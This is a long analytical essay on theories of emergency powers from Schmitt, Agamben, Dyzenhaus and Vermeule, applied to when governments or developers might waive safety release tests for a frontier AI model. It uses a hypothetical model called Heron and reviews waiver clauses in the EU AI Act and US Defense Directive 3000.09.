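Agamben's account begins in revolutionary France, where the Constituent Assembly created the state of siege in 1791 as a military measure. A law of 1797 and a Napoleonic decree of 1811 created a "fictitious", or political, version that a government could use at home without a real siege. *Usages et abus de l’état de siège en France*, a separate study of French legal and political sources, supports this part of the account and finds that the political version was very convenient for repression.

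After the Franco-Prussian War and the Paris Commune uprising, forty French departments were in a state of siege, some of them until 1876. Parliament then took back the power to declare one. Under a law of 1878, a state of siege required a statute and an imminent danger from foreign war or armed insurrection. If the chamber was not sitting, the head of state could act alone but had to summon parliament within two days. Agamben reports this without dwelling on it, although it is evidence that the drift toward permanence can be reversed.

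The First World War is a better example for Agamben's argument. President Poincaré put the whole of France in a state of siege on 2 August 1914, and it lasted until October 1919, eleven months after the fighting stopped. Even neutral Switzerland gave its government "unlimited power" to protect the country. After the war, governments used similar methods to defend their currencies. The French parliament granted special financial powers for four months in 1924, and in 1935 Pierre Laval's government issued more than five hundred decrees with the force of law. The left under Léon Blum attacked this as a "fascist" practice, but two years later Blum was in office and asked for full powers himself. He didn't get them, but his successor did. Blum's change of mind is probably the most persuasive detail in this history, because it shows how a method can survive a change of government.

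Agamben counts more than 250 occasions on which Germany used its emergency clause, and he concludes that constitutional dictatorship leads "inevitably" to a totalitarian regime. "Inevitably" is much too strong. He notes a relative pause in the use of the clause between 1925 and 1929, and Switzerland came through two world wars without becoming totalitarian.

Charles de Gaulle used the emergency article of France's 1958 constitution in April 1961, and no president had used it again when Agamben wrote. Agamben says that declared emergencies have given way to security as "the normal technique of government", though one could instead count the article's disuse as a success. He may be right, but if both declaring an emergency and not declaring one support his thesis, it is unclear what would count against it.

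The last piece of evidence is the military order that President George W. Bush issued on 13 November 2001. A law passed the month before had let the attorney general detain foreigners suspected of endangering national security, but required the government to charge or expel them within seven days. Bush's order set no time limit and provided for trial by military commission. Agamben writes that it erased the legal status of the men the United States took to its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. They were not prisoners of war and nobody had accused them of a crime, so they were only "detainees".

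### How a measure outlasts its crisis

These episodes contain most of a mechanism, although Agamben never sets it out. Parliament grants a broad power in wartime because it is in a hurry. Officials find the power useful, and after the war they keep using it by treating other problems, such as a falling currency, as emergencies. The opposition objects to this but drops its objection when it takes office.

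*The State of Emergency, Capitalism and the Rule of Law* (Neocleous, 2006), a Marxist critique of the whole debate, is more helpful on the legal details. A government can keep re-enacting an emergency measure, fail to repeal it, or move it into ordinary law. Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act of 1922, which allowed internment without trial, was supposed to last a year. The authorities renewed it annually until 1928, extended it for five years, and then made it permanent. When Britain passed a temporary law against terrorism in 1974, the home secretary said nobody would want such powers "a moment longer than is necessary", but the law became permanent in 1989. In Kenya, the colonial government announced the end of an eight-year emergency in 1959 and immediately issued two ordinances that gave it nearly the same powers.

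The hypothetical 90-day waiver for Heron could become permanent in the same ways. The safety officer could sign a new form every quarter, or the company could leave out the end date. The company could also rewrite its rule so that supplying security firms no longer counts as a release. After two or three years, most staff would not know there had been a waiver.

Agamben describes this pattern but doesn't explain why people let it happen. He offers a theory about law in general. A legal rule, like a word in a dictionary, refers to nothing in particular until somebody uses it, and he thinks law reaches real life only by suspending itself. Even if that is true, it is true everywhere and always, so it can't explain why the French state of siege ended in 1919 while the Northern Irish Act stayed in force.

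Political incentives seem a more promising explanation than Agamben's theory for why exceptions become permanent. A minister who lets a security power lapse will get the blame if a bomb goes off the following week, whereas the people the power harms are often few, foreign or unpopular. Renewing the power also takes less effort than reforming it. If this explanation is right, emergencies should end sooner when they inconvenience voters, which Agamben's theory doesn't predict.

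Agamben also seems to think that the wording of the rules makes little difference. In *Law's Disappearance*, a chapter sympathetic to Agamben but critical of his use of history, Cercel quotes his claim that since the First World War the exception's development "is independent of its constitutional and legislative formalization". If he is right, there is little point in drafting emergency clauses carefully.

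### Was Guantánamo lawless?

The most damaging objection to Agamben's account of Guantánamo is that law pervaded the camp. In *Guantánamo Bay and the Annihilation of the Exception*, Johns (2005) describes it as "a work of legal representation and classification" and argues that its procedures helped officials avoid the experience of deciding anything. This is nearly the opposite of what a reader of Schmitt would expect.

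Brännström (2008), in *How I learned to stop worrying and use the legal argument*, describes the legal measures governing the detentions. Bush's order relied on an authorisation from Congress. The Defense Department issued instructions for the military commissions in 2003 and 2004, and in May 2004 it added a yearly review of whether each prisoner still needed to be held. That June the Supreme Court ruled that the prisoners could challenge their detention in federal court. Nine days later the department set up another body to check whether each prisoner was an "enemy combatant".

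Agamben can reply that very little of this protected anyone. The 2001 order barred the prisoners from seeking a remedy in any American court, foreign court or international tribunal, and the new review tribunals did not have to follow ordinary rules of evidence. A man whom the army holds for years under three sets of procedures is not obviously better off than one it holds under none. This is a good reply, but it implies that the trouble was bad rules and closed courts. Better rules and open courts might then have helped, yet Agamben has told us not to look for a solution there.

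Lawyers for the Guantánamo prisoners used legal argument against the camp, with mixed results. After the 2004 ruling, Congress passed a law to keep these cases out of the courts. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover cases already under way, and that the military commissions were unlawful as they stood. Congress passed another law, and in 2008 the Court restored the prisoners' right to challenge their detention. The camp still held prisoners more than twenty years after it opened. Brännström thinks legal argument was among the best means of opposing the camp, and she seems right, though it was very slow.

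Humphreys complains that Agamben leaves judges out entirely and treats parliaments as a side issue. This matters because parliament's role in emergencies varies widely between countries. Of 147 constitutions with emergency clauses in one study, 50 let the executive declare an emergency alone, 49 required parliament to confirm the declaration, and 16 let only the legislature decide.

His main British example is a 2004 case about eight foreigners whom the government was holding indefinitely without trial as terrorism suspects. The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency because they considered this largely a political question. But they ruled that the detention was out of proportion to the threat, and that it was irrational to lock up only foreigners when citizens could be terrorists too. Schmitt gave the sovereign both the decision that an emergency exists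 and the decision about how to respond. The judges left the first to the government and limited the second. The government then replaced detention with house arrest and electronic tags, which was a modest improvement.

Humphreys also suggests the most charitable defence of Agamben, which is that ignoring the details of cases may let him see the long-term trend that limits what any court can achieve. That may be true, but one can only establish a trend in law by examining the cases.

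### What talk of exceptions can hide

Neocleous thinks Agamben is wrong to say that emergencies suspend the law. Constitutions provide for emergency powers, statutes spell them out, and courts usually approve. Governments have also used emergency powers for purposes largely unrelated to war. Britain used its Emergency Powers Act of 1920 mainly against strikers, and in 1926 the government kept its emergency powers in force for eight months over a general strike that lasted a few days. By one estimate, 44 of the 67 emergency decrees that German governments issued between October 1922 and 1925 concerned economic, fiscal or social problems. In his view, anyone who asks for a return to normal is therefore asking for the system that produced the emergency powers. He concludes that the left should stop appealing to the rule of law and accept the need for revolutionary violence.

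Neocleous's history is better than Agamben's, but it doesn't support his suggestion that "normal times" are a myth. Internment and jury trial may both rest on a statute, but they treat a prisoner very differently. If normal times were a myth, it would also be hard to say that emergency powers ever made anything worse.

Jef Huysmans, a scholar of security politics, objected in *The Jargon of Exception* (2008) that theorists of the exception picture a sovereign directly facing an individual and overlook the society between them, with its parties, unions, newspapers and campaigns. Agamben might answer that very little stands between the two inside a camp. But the people who decide whether the camp stays open live outside it, in a society where there is still plenty of politics.

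### Covid-19 and the length of emergencies

Agamben applied the theory to Covid-19 in an essay called "The Invention of an Epidemic", published in February 2020, when Italy had recorded about a dozen deaths from the disease. He called the country's emergency measures irrational and unfounded, and suggested that governments which could no longer use terrorism to justify exceptional powers had found an ideal pretext in an epidemic. By the end of the year the virus had killed more than 70,000 people in Italy. The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, an old friend, replied that Agamben had once advised him to ignore the doctors who said he needed a heart transplant, and that he would probably have died if he had followed that advice.

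Agamben was badly wrong about the virus, but he could still have been right about the measures against it. Italy's government extended its Covid-19 emergency several times, then let it expire on 31 March 2022, after 26 months. The American national emergency over Covid-19 ended in April 2023. These are only two countries, though Italy is the one he was writing about.

Agamben's earlier protest against fingerprinting has held up better. Bull (2004), in *States don't really mind their citizens dying*, reports that Agamben gave up an academic visit to the United States because he didn't want to be fingerprinted there, which he saw as part of a new "normal" relationship between citizens and the state. Fingerprinting at the American border did become routine. This is roughly what the duller explanation would predict, since lockdowns burdened nearly every voter, while the fingerprint rule falls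 on foreign visitors, who can't vote.

In the 1970s, a US Senate committee discovered that four old national emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933 and another from the Korean War. According to Neocleous, the four emergencies gave effect to 470 provisions of federal law. Little recounts for the History Channel that Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and required presidents to renew any new emergency every year to keep it in force.

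The Act has not stopped emergencies from accumulating. Fortune (2019) counted 58 declarations since 1979, of which 31 were still in effect. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a more recent figure in its title. The oldest entry in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, dated June 2026, is the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, which was most recently renewed in November 2025. Declarations have also become more frequent. The Spokesman-Review reports that presidents declared an average of about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, and that Donald Trump declared as many in the first month of his second term.

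These numbers only partly support Agamben on duration, because 27 of the 58 emergencies (47%) had ended by 2019. They support him much less on severity, because most of the long-lived emergencies exist to maintain economic sanctions. The Iranian one, for example, blocks Iranian government property. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, whereas many other constitutions let the head of state suspend basic rights. The powers that The Preamble mentions include one to waive the laws on dumping garbage at sea. A country can have dozens of emergencies of this kind and still hold elections and lose cases in court.

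Figures from other countries are rougher. Humphreys cites estimates that 30 countries were in some form of emergency in 1978 and 70 in 1986, but these measure how common emergencies were, not how long each one lasted. Neocleous names seven countries whose emergencies were permanent in law or in practice, but gives end dates for four: Pakistan's lasted 8 years, Ireland's 19, Zimbabwe's 25 and Zambia's 27.

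In *Emergencies* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether the content of emergency clauses matters. They compared constitutions by how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. They found that the more power a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. Basic rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. They think the most likely reason is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The study does not measure how long emergencies last, and countries with strong executives may differ in other ways. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the exception develops in the same way whatever the constitution says.

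The American Act shows how much wording can matter. It originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against such votes in another case, and Congress amended the Act so that the president could veto the resolution. A president can now continue an emergency with the support of just over a third of either house. The Covid-19 emergency ended because Joe Biden signed the resolution. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions.

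## Do these theories predict that release review would be overridden?

These theories do not by themselves predict that release review would be overridden. Schmitt's definition of the sovereign is compatible with every way a dispute over a release gate could end, whether the person in charge waives the gate or enforces it. Readers who expect waivers after reading Schmitt have added an assumption about what that person wants. Their prediction depends mostly on that assumption, which may well be right.

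### A definition that fits every outcome

On two readings of Schmitt, we can't identify the sovereign until we know the result of an emergency. Dyzenhaus's *The Constitution of Law* (2006), a study of emergencies in Britain and other common-law countries, reads him as saying that we learn who the sovereign is by seeing who gets to decide. Opinio Juris' *Carl Schmitt and Emergencies, a Really Fast Comment* (2008) says more bluntly that what matters is who holds power once the whole system has been thrown aside. Suppose a president orders the release of a model that failed its test. If everyone obeys, the president is sovereign. If a court blocks the order and the president gives in, the court looks sovereign, and if the developer refuses to hand the model over and gets away with it, the developer does.

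Schmitt did partly narrow down who the sovereign could be. As Dyzenhaus explains, Schmitt thought the sovereign must be able to act decisively, which ruled out judges and parliaments and left the executive. This is a prediction that could be wrong. But it depends on a view about which institutions can act fast, and someone could accept his definition of the sovereign while rejecting that view.

Schmitt's definition of sovereignty fits whether release review is overridden or upheld, so it gives no reason to expect either. In the same way, the definition of "winner" fits the result of every horse race but gives no reason to bet on a particular horse. A defender of Schmitt might fairly reply that he was offering a definition, and that definitions aren't supposed to forecast anything.

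The theory has a similar problem with emergencies. If the sovereign alone decides what counts as one, as Liberal Currents' *Why Liberals Must Confront Carl Schmitt and the Logic of Trumpism* emphasises, no fact could show that a declared emergency was bogus. The critic John Brenkman, whose argument History News Network summarises, replies that Schmitt and Agamben obscure the difference between declaring an emergency and justifying it. If a president declares that a rival's new model threatens the nation, other people can examine the evidence and find it weak. Brenkman thinks democracies often correct themselves when this happens. Even if they don't, outsiders can still check the president's claim.

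### Waiving a gate or imposing one

A state of exception could be used to waive a safety review or to block a release, depending on what ordinary law requires. In a country whose statutes require a safety test, the emergency measure might be to skip it. In the United States, where little law could stop a civilian release, a more natural emergency measure would be to forbid one. Schmitt's argument supports a president who withholds a model for fear that it could break into power stations just as well as one who rushes a model out for fear of a rival.

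To predict a waiver, one has to add a premise about motives, and different premises predict different things.

A government at war wants useful weapons quickly, so it might well give its own forces a model that had failed a safety test. But it also tries to keep weapons away from the enemy. We should therefore expect war to bring a waiver for the army and quite possibly a stricter gate for everyone else.

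A race with a rival state is a reason to expect a waiver only if releasing the model helps win the race. Release might help if revenue from customers pays for the next model or if soldiers need practice with this one. But a developer can get much of the benefit by using the model in-house to write code and run experiments, and a public launch lets the rival study it. Someone who cared only about the race might therefore skip the tests before internal use and still delay the launch.

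The third possible premise is that the decider gains from an early release, through votes, revenue or a higher share price. This predicts a public launch whether or not there is an emergency, since the emergency is only an excuse.

Once we assume any of these premises, Schmitt adds only the claim that the law won't prevent release review from being overridden. That claim is still important and testable.

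### Four claims that could turn out false

Schmitt's theory and Agamben's yield at least four claims about release gates that evidence could count against:

1. Written limits do not stop a determined decider.
2. One body has the last word.
3. No outside body reviews the decision in time to matter.
4. The measure outlasts its emergency.

The last prediction is Agamben's, and the others are Schmitt's, or at least follow from a natural reading of him. They can fail separately. For example, a president might ignore every written limit and still restore the gate a month later.

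The claim about written limits would be weakened if an official plainly wanted a release, had the means to get it, and gave up because a rule forbade it. Researchers would have to establish beforehand that the official wanted the release, using speeches, memos or earlier attempts. Otherwise they could dismiss any official who obeyed the rule as not having been determined. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012) describes one such case outside AI. President Obama's policy was to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay, and his opponents in Congress blocked it by attaching conditions to spending bills. A written limit therefore defeated a president on a matter of national security, but it also kept the prison open, which supports Agamben's account.

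A stable arrangement in which different bodies control different parts of the decision, and none can overrule the rest, would be evidence against a single final authority. In 2004, for example, British judges accepted that there was a terrorist emergency but rejected the government's response to it. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, whose 1948 book on emergency rule Dyzenhaus discusses, wanted to build in such a division from the start by never letting those who would wield emergency powers decide when to begin using them, though he conceded that Abraham Lincoln, his greatest example, had appointed himself.

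Release gates may divide power more than most emergencies do. A regulator, a court and the developer might each be able to stop a release, but none could bring one about alone. Schmitt would presumably answer that in a serious crisis one of them would force the others to go along. That may be right, but it is then a prediction about the use of force, which observers can check.

The claim about outside review has the most evidence, and that evidence is mixed. In *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration*, LeClercq (2022) collected the 51 lower federal court decisions from September 2020 to July 2021 that reviewed American agencies' pandemic measures under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make and defend their decisions. The agencies lost more than half of these cases. In January 2022 the Supreme Court also blocked a rule that would have made large employers require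 some 80 million workers to be vaccinated or to wear masks and be tested.

These results count against the idea that judges always give way in a crisis, although LeClercq concedes that they mostly did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in the financial crisis of 2008. However, the 51 rulings came at least half a year into the pandemic. That can be soon enough for a rule about loans or visas, which keeps affecting people until someone stops it. A ruling that late couldn't undo the release of a model's weights, which a developer can publish in an afternoon. The vaccine case also shows that outside review doesn't always favour caution, because the Court struck down a safety measure. Judges who are willing to review emergency decisions might remove a gate as readily as they protect one.

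To judge whether a waiver has outlasted its emergency, we can look at how the next model is treated, since a model that is already out will usually stay out either way. The exception has ended if the next model has to pass the original test, but Agamben's claim survives if that model also gets a waiver, or passes because someone has raised the limit. Somebody should also say in advance what would count as the end of the emergency. A war can end with an armistice, but a technological race with another country may have no clear end, and then nobody can say that the waiver has outlasted it. Among declared emergencies in general, many have lasted for decades and many have ended.

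### Can law govern an emergency?

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus thinks it can, but his standard is demanding. He distinguishes rule *by* law, where an official can point to a statute that permits what he does, from the rule *of* law, where the official must also respect principles such as a fair hearing. A black hole is an area of power with no legal control. A grey hole has some, but so little that officials can do more or less as they please.

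One of Dyzenhaus's examples is a British regulation from the Second World War that let a minister detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was of hostile origins or associations. In 1942 the Law Lords held that the minister's word was enough. Lord Atkin, the only dissenter, thought a court could ask what the cause was. South African judges later followed the majority's reasoning in the case of Albie Sachs, whom the apartheid police were holding for interrogation, and refused to order that he be given reading or writing materials. According to Dyzenhaus, the decision encouraged the security forces to believe they could torture detainees with impunity.

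A waiver clause could easily contain the same four words, allowing a minister to release a model that failed its test whenever he has "reasonable cause to believe" that national security requires it. How far the clause limited him would depend on whether judges read it as Atkin did. On the majority's reading, he would only have to believe in good faith that he had reasonable cause, and courts could not test his grounds.

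Dyzenhaus argues that grey holes are worse than black ones, because they let a government do what it likes while claiming to respect the law. A little legality, he writes, can be "more lethal to the rule of law than none". He therefore prefers Justice Thomas's opinion in a 2004 Supreme Court case on enemy combatants to the main opinion. Thomas would have let the president detain them without authorisation from Congress, while the main opinion found that authorisation in a vague permission to use force and treated a military tribunal as an adequate hearing. By the same argument, a president who openly overrides a release test does less damage to the rule of law than one who sends the model to a panel that always approves it.

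It seems doubtful that a review panel which always says yes is worse than an open override. Such a panel may well mislead the public for a while, but it makes somebody write down reasons. Lawyers and journalists can use those reasons later, as lawyers for the Guantánamo prisoners used the camp's feeble procedures. An open override may leave nothing on paper to challenge. Which is worse depends on whether people treat the panel's approval as final, and that will vary.

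The book itself contains the strongest criticism of the broader view. Dyzenhaus describes the judicial record in emergencies as "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous", and then argues that such facts shouldn't determine how we understand law. That is a respectable position about what law is, but a forecast has to take the record into account. The broader view still supports a conditional prediction that law can control an emergency if the legislature provides for real review and the judges are willing to carry it out. Britain partly met these conditions after 2001, when, as Dyzenhaus notes, foreign terrorism suspects could challenge the case against them before a tribunal with expertise in national security. A similar tribunal could hear disputes over release tests if its members could understand the results.

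Somebody would still have to challenge the waiver in court. *The Constitution of Law* (2008), a review of David Dyzenhaus's book of the same name in the Canadian Journal of Law and Jurisprudence, quotes his definition of the rule of law as principles that "protect individuals from arbitrary action from the state". Most of his examples involve a prisoner, who knows that the state has locked him up and has a strong reason to sue. When a government waives a test, the people at risk are those whom someone may later rob or poison with the model's help. They don't know that they will be the victims, and a court might not let them sue even if they did.

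Two other legal scholars have tried to design something sturdier, and Dyzenhaus rejects both proposals. Oren Gross would have officials break the law openly when they must, then ask the public to forgive them. Dyzenhaus replies, convincingly, that officials would soon learn to count on forgiveness. Bruce Ackerman would require the legislature to approve an emergency almost at once and to renew it at short intervals, by a larger majority each time. The objection to Ackerman is that he expects judges to enforce this scheme although he thinks they fail in emergencies. But counting votes is much easier than second-guessing a claim of military necessity, so judges who won't question such a claim might still enforce the voting rules.

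### Are the holes unavoidable?

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, accepts the description of black and grey holes but draws the opposite conclusion. Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, argues that American law has such holes built into it and that removing them is impracticable. The black holes are exemptions, such as the Administrative Procedure Act's exclusion of military functions. Grey holes arise from elastic standards like "reasonableness" and "good cause". Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, explains that on this account courts stretch these standards during a crisis, so that review continues but constrains almost nothing.

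Vermeule thinks this is inevitable for two reasons. Lawmakers cannot write precise rules for a government so large and varied, so they write vague ones. And judges believe that the executive knows more than they do, especially in an emergency, and fear the harm they might cause by wrongly blocking it. The second reason applies especially to frontier models. A judge who has to choose between a classified report on a rival's progress and a technical argument about a cyber benchmark will probably feel unqualified to judge either.

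Epstein (2023), in *Administrative Law Consequentialism*, tested the prediction that lower courts became more deferential after the attacks of 11 September. Epstein examined 296 decisions, from 1971 on, about whether the government could keep documents secret on national security grounds. Courts sided fully with the government in 70.7% of the 157 cases before the attacks and 74.1% of the 139 after them, a difference that could easily be chance.

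Epstein overstates this result by treating it as substantial evidence against Vermeule. The estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 14, and a 14-point rise would matter a good deal. The later group also includes cases up to 2018, long after the sense of emergency had faded. And requests for old documents are seldom urgent, whereas Vermeule argues that judges defer partly because they fear delay. The data do show that the attacks didn't transform this area of law, and that the government was already winning about seven in ten cases when there was no real emergency.

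The 51 pandemic cases don't settle the matter either. *From Executive to Administration* (2008) notes that Vermeule was writing about national security emergencies, not economic or natural ones, so the cases don't refute his theory. The theory's predictions for AI therefore depend on how officials describe the problem. Vermeule would expect judges to defer if officials justify a waiver by the threat from a rival state, but the argument for deference is much weaker if they cite jobs and growth.

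Vermeule's biggest mistake is probably inferring that this hole is unavoidable because some holes are. A legislature can't remove every vague word from its statutes, but it can set a numerical limit for a particular test and make a particular waiver expire after 30 days. *A review of The Executive Unbound*, in the Claremont Review of Books, argues that vague standards have strengthened the courts at the president's expense, because judges choose how closely to look. This suggests that judges could look closely in an emergency if they wanted to, though it doesn't show that they would.

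### Politics in place of law

Vermeule and Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, had already argued in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that constitutional rules need not stay as strict in a crisis. Their book *The Executive Unbound* (2010) goes further. According to Huq's review, it argues that neither law nor Congress nor the courts meaningfully constrain the American executive, in emergencies or in ordinary times. They argue that Congress reacts too late and then hands over broad powers, and that courts act even later. Posner and Vermeule report that court orders account for less than 4% of releases from Guantánamo.

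Unlike Schmitt, they don't conclude that a president can do anything. Presidents want to win re-election and be remembered well. Voters can't see everything a president sees, so they have to guess whether he is acting for them or for himself. A president with good motives therefore does things that one with bad motives would be unwilling to do, such as sharing information, appointing people from the other party or giving power to an independent commission. These actions make him more credible and also limit what he can do.

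This theory predicts that a president who wants to waive a release test will first consider whether the public would trust the decision. If it would not, he might publish the test results, brief opposition leaders or let outside experts examine the model. He will do none of this if the waiver is already popular, regardless of what the statute requires.

Huq answers with an example from September 2008. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority. When the meeting broke up in disorder, Paulson went down on one knee before Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, and begged for legislation. There was an especially strong case for an unbound executive at that moment, since officials expected a depression and few members of Congress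 understood the markets involved. Posner and Vermeule reply that Congress pushed back only somewhat and mostly followed the executive's lead. They are right about the outcome, but their reply doesn't explain why Paulson begged Congress for legislation.

Huq seems right to conclude that law and politics work together. An independent commission is a convincing sign of good faith only if the president can't abolish it at will, and law is usually what prevents that. Lawfare raises the related question of whether politics would restrain presidents as well as it does now if everyone gave up the idea that law should restrain them. It might not, because one of the most effective things an opponent can say is that the president broke the law.

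The theory can also become as hard to refute as Schmitt's. According to The Argument's *The Nazi philosopher behind the postliberal right*, Posner and Vermeule dismissed the Supreme Court's rulings in favour of Guantánamo prisoners as little more than symbolism. The 4% figure gives them some support, but a government that expects to lose in court may release a prisoner before the judge rules, and that release wouldn't be credited to the court.

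Political restraint also depends on voters finding out, and the public may never learn that a model failed its release test or that anyone waived the requirement to pass. Concern for his reputation would therefore restrain a president least when he could keep the waiver secret.

### Heron fails its test

Suppose a country has written the Heron developer's rule into law, including its limit of 20 practice networks. The president may waive the rule for 90 days if she has reasonable cause to believe that national security requires it. She must send her reasons to the legislature within a week, and a court with security clearance may review them.

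Heron again breaks into 31. On Monday the intelligence service reports that a rival state has a similar model and is about six weeks ahead. The president wants the armed forces and the power companies to have Heron by Friday, and the developer would like to release it to the public the same day.

She has formally declared the emergency by signing the declaration. For Schmitt that would settle the matter, because nobody else is entitled to say that six weeks is not an emergency. The same would be true if she had decided that Heron itself was the emergency and impounded it. Dyzenhaus would want the court to ask how good the report is and whether releasing Heron would do anything about the six weeks. The second question is hard for the government. Giving Heron to power companies might help them find their own weak points, but it won't make the next model arrive sooner, and a public launch is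 even harder to connect with the threat. Vermeule would expect the court to hear the case politely and accept the report. On the view in *The Executive Unbound*, she would worry less about the court than about being believed. If her government had raised false alarms before, she would probably show the report to the opposition. Agamben might think the declaration hardly mattered, since governments now take such measures in the name of security without declaring anything.

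The president can sign a waiver, but only the developer's staff can release Heron, and they get little attention in any of these theories. The waiver takes effect on Friday if the staff agree, but if they refuse, she can try to compel them. Under Schmitt's theory, the result would show who was sovereign.

The legislature could object, but it must wait a week for the president's reasons. The developer's safety officer can complain to the court, though she may lose her job, and a rival company might sue. But if the court needs two weeks to read the evidence, Heron will have been out for at least ten days by the time it rules. A judge could still order the developer to cut off access, but if the developer had published the weights, even a correct ruling against the president would have no practical effect. A two-day hearing before the release would therefore protect the public more than a thorough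 one afterwards, even with worse evidence. If the court did order a halt and the president ignored it, the waiver would have become an override, and the claim that written limits don't stop a determined decider would have passed a serious test.

The waiver runs out on day 90. If the rival is still ahead, officials will say that the country must catch up, and if the country has overtaken it, they will say that it must keep its lead. Agamben's prediction looks strong here, because officials will have a reason to renew either way. Schmitt would leave the decision to the president. Under Ackerman's scheme, a renewal would need, say, 60% of the legislature and the next one 70%, so a fairly small minority could soon bring the gate back. Posner and Vermeule would expect the president to restore it if criminals had used Heron to black out a city by then, but perhaps not otherwise. The developer's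 next model breaks into 34 networks, so its review will show whether the limit of 20 is still enforced.

If Heron is released on Friday and most people approve, the case will do little to distinguish the theories. Schmitt, Vermeule and *The Executive Unbound* can all explain it, and so can Dyzenhaus if the president had reasonable cause. Cases where law and public opinion conflict would be more useful. Suppose the public badly wants Heron but the court forbids its release. If law can govern emergencies, Heron will stay in the laboratory, whereas Posner and Vermeule would expect it to be released. If the waiver is legal but voters strongly oppose it, Posner and Vermeule would expect the president to back down, and Schmitt's theory would not explain why she did.

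## Who may waive AI testing under the rules already written?

Under existing rules, the people who may waive AI testing mostly work for the organisation that wants to use the system. In the American military they are the deputy secretary of defense and a board in the office of the department's technology chief. In civilian agencies the decision belongs to chief AI officers, and in AI companies to executives. The European Union usually requires a separate regulator to agree first. Most of the real clauses require much less than the Heron example, in which the president faced a 90-day limit and had to give reasons that a court could review.

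### Europe waives the procedure but keeps the standard

The EU AI Act regulates systems according to their use. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, tools police use to assess evidence, and safety components in the electricity supply. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself.

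Article 46 of the Act allows waivers, which it calls derogations. A national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, may let a particular system into use before the provider has finished the assessment. Its reasons must be exceptional and concern public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment, which it must do without undue delay.

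Suppose hackers are attacking a country's power grid, and the grid operator wants Heron to isolate the infected substations. Article 46 lets the regulator authorise this without the usual procedure, but only if it concludes that Heron meets the Act's substantive requirements. Heron's developer had a looser clause, under which the safety officer could approve a model that had failed its test.

The regulator must also tell the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. Otherwise the Commission consults the country concerned and decides whether the authorisation is justified. If the Commission finds that it isn't, the regulator must withdraw it.

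In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may use the system first and ask for authorisation during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using it at once and discard the results. Discarding a list of suspects is a sensible remedy, but it helps less if officers have already arrested someone because of the list.

The conformity rules and the Article 46 waiver have little to do with the release of a frontier model. The Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks but doesn't make them get approval before a launch, so there is no approval for Article 46 to waive. The conformity rules start to matter later, when somebody builds the model into a system for a high-risk use.

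The Act originally applied the high-risk rules to most of the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under the later timetable, providers don't yet have to complete the assessments that Article 46 would let them postpone.

Article 2(3) is a much broader exemption than Article 46, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. It excludes from the Act AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army therefore doesn't need a derogation, for the same reason that Heron's developer didn't need a waiver to run the model in-house. A government must give exceptional reasons to use Article 46, but Article 2(3) only requires that the system serve one of these purposes exclusively. If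 a police force borrowed the army's software to follow a protest, the Act would apply again. But the Act doesn't define national security, and the EU treaties leave that subject to each member state.

### Urgent military need

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the armed forces. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before a military service fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

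At the second review, the officials verify, among other things, that operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it. In cases of "urgent military need", any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an end date for a waiver or require the deputy secretary to give reasons.

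This waiver applies only to the senior-level review, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* also explains. The duty to test the weapon is in a different section of the directive. That duty and the duty to obtain a legal review apply however the service buys the weapon. If the deputy secretary signed a waiver, the service would still have to test the weapon, but the three senior officials would no longer check that it had done so properly. Losing that check matters because a service that urgently wants a weapon is not the best judge of whether it has tested it enough.

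Congress has since supplied some of what the clause lacked. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces a provision that requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must describe the weapon and give the waiver's rationale and expected duration. It must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex. Congress may learn of the waiver only after the weapon is in the field, but an official who must explain a waiver to a hostile committee within a month will probably consider it more carefully.

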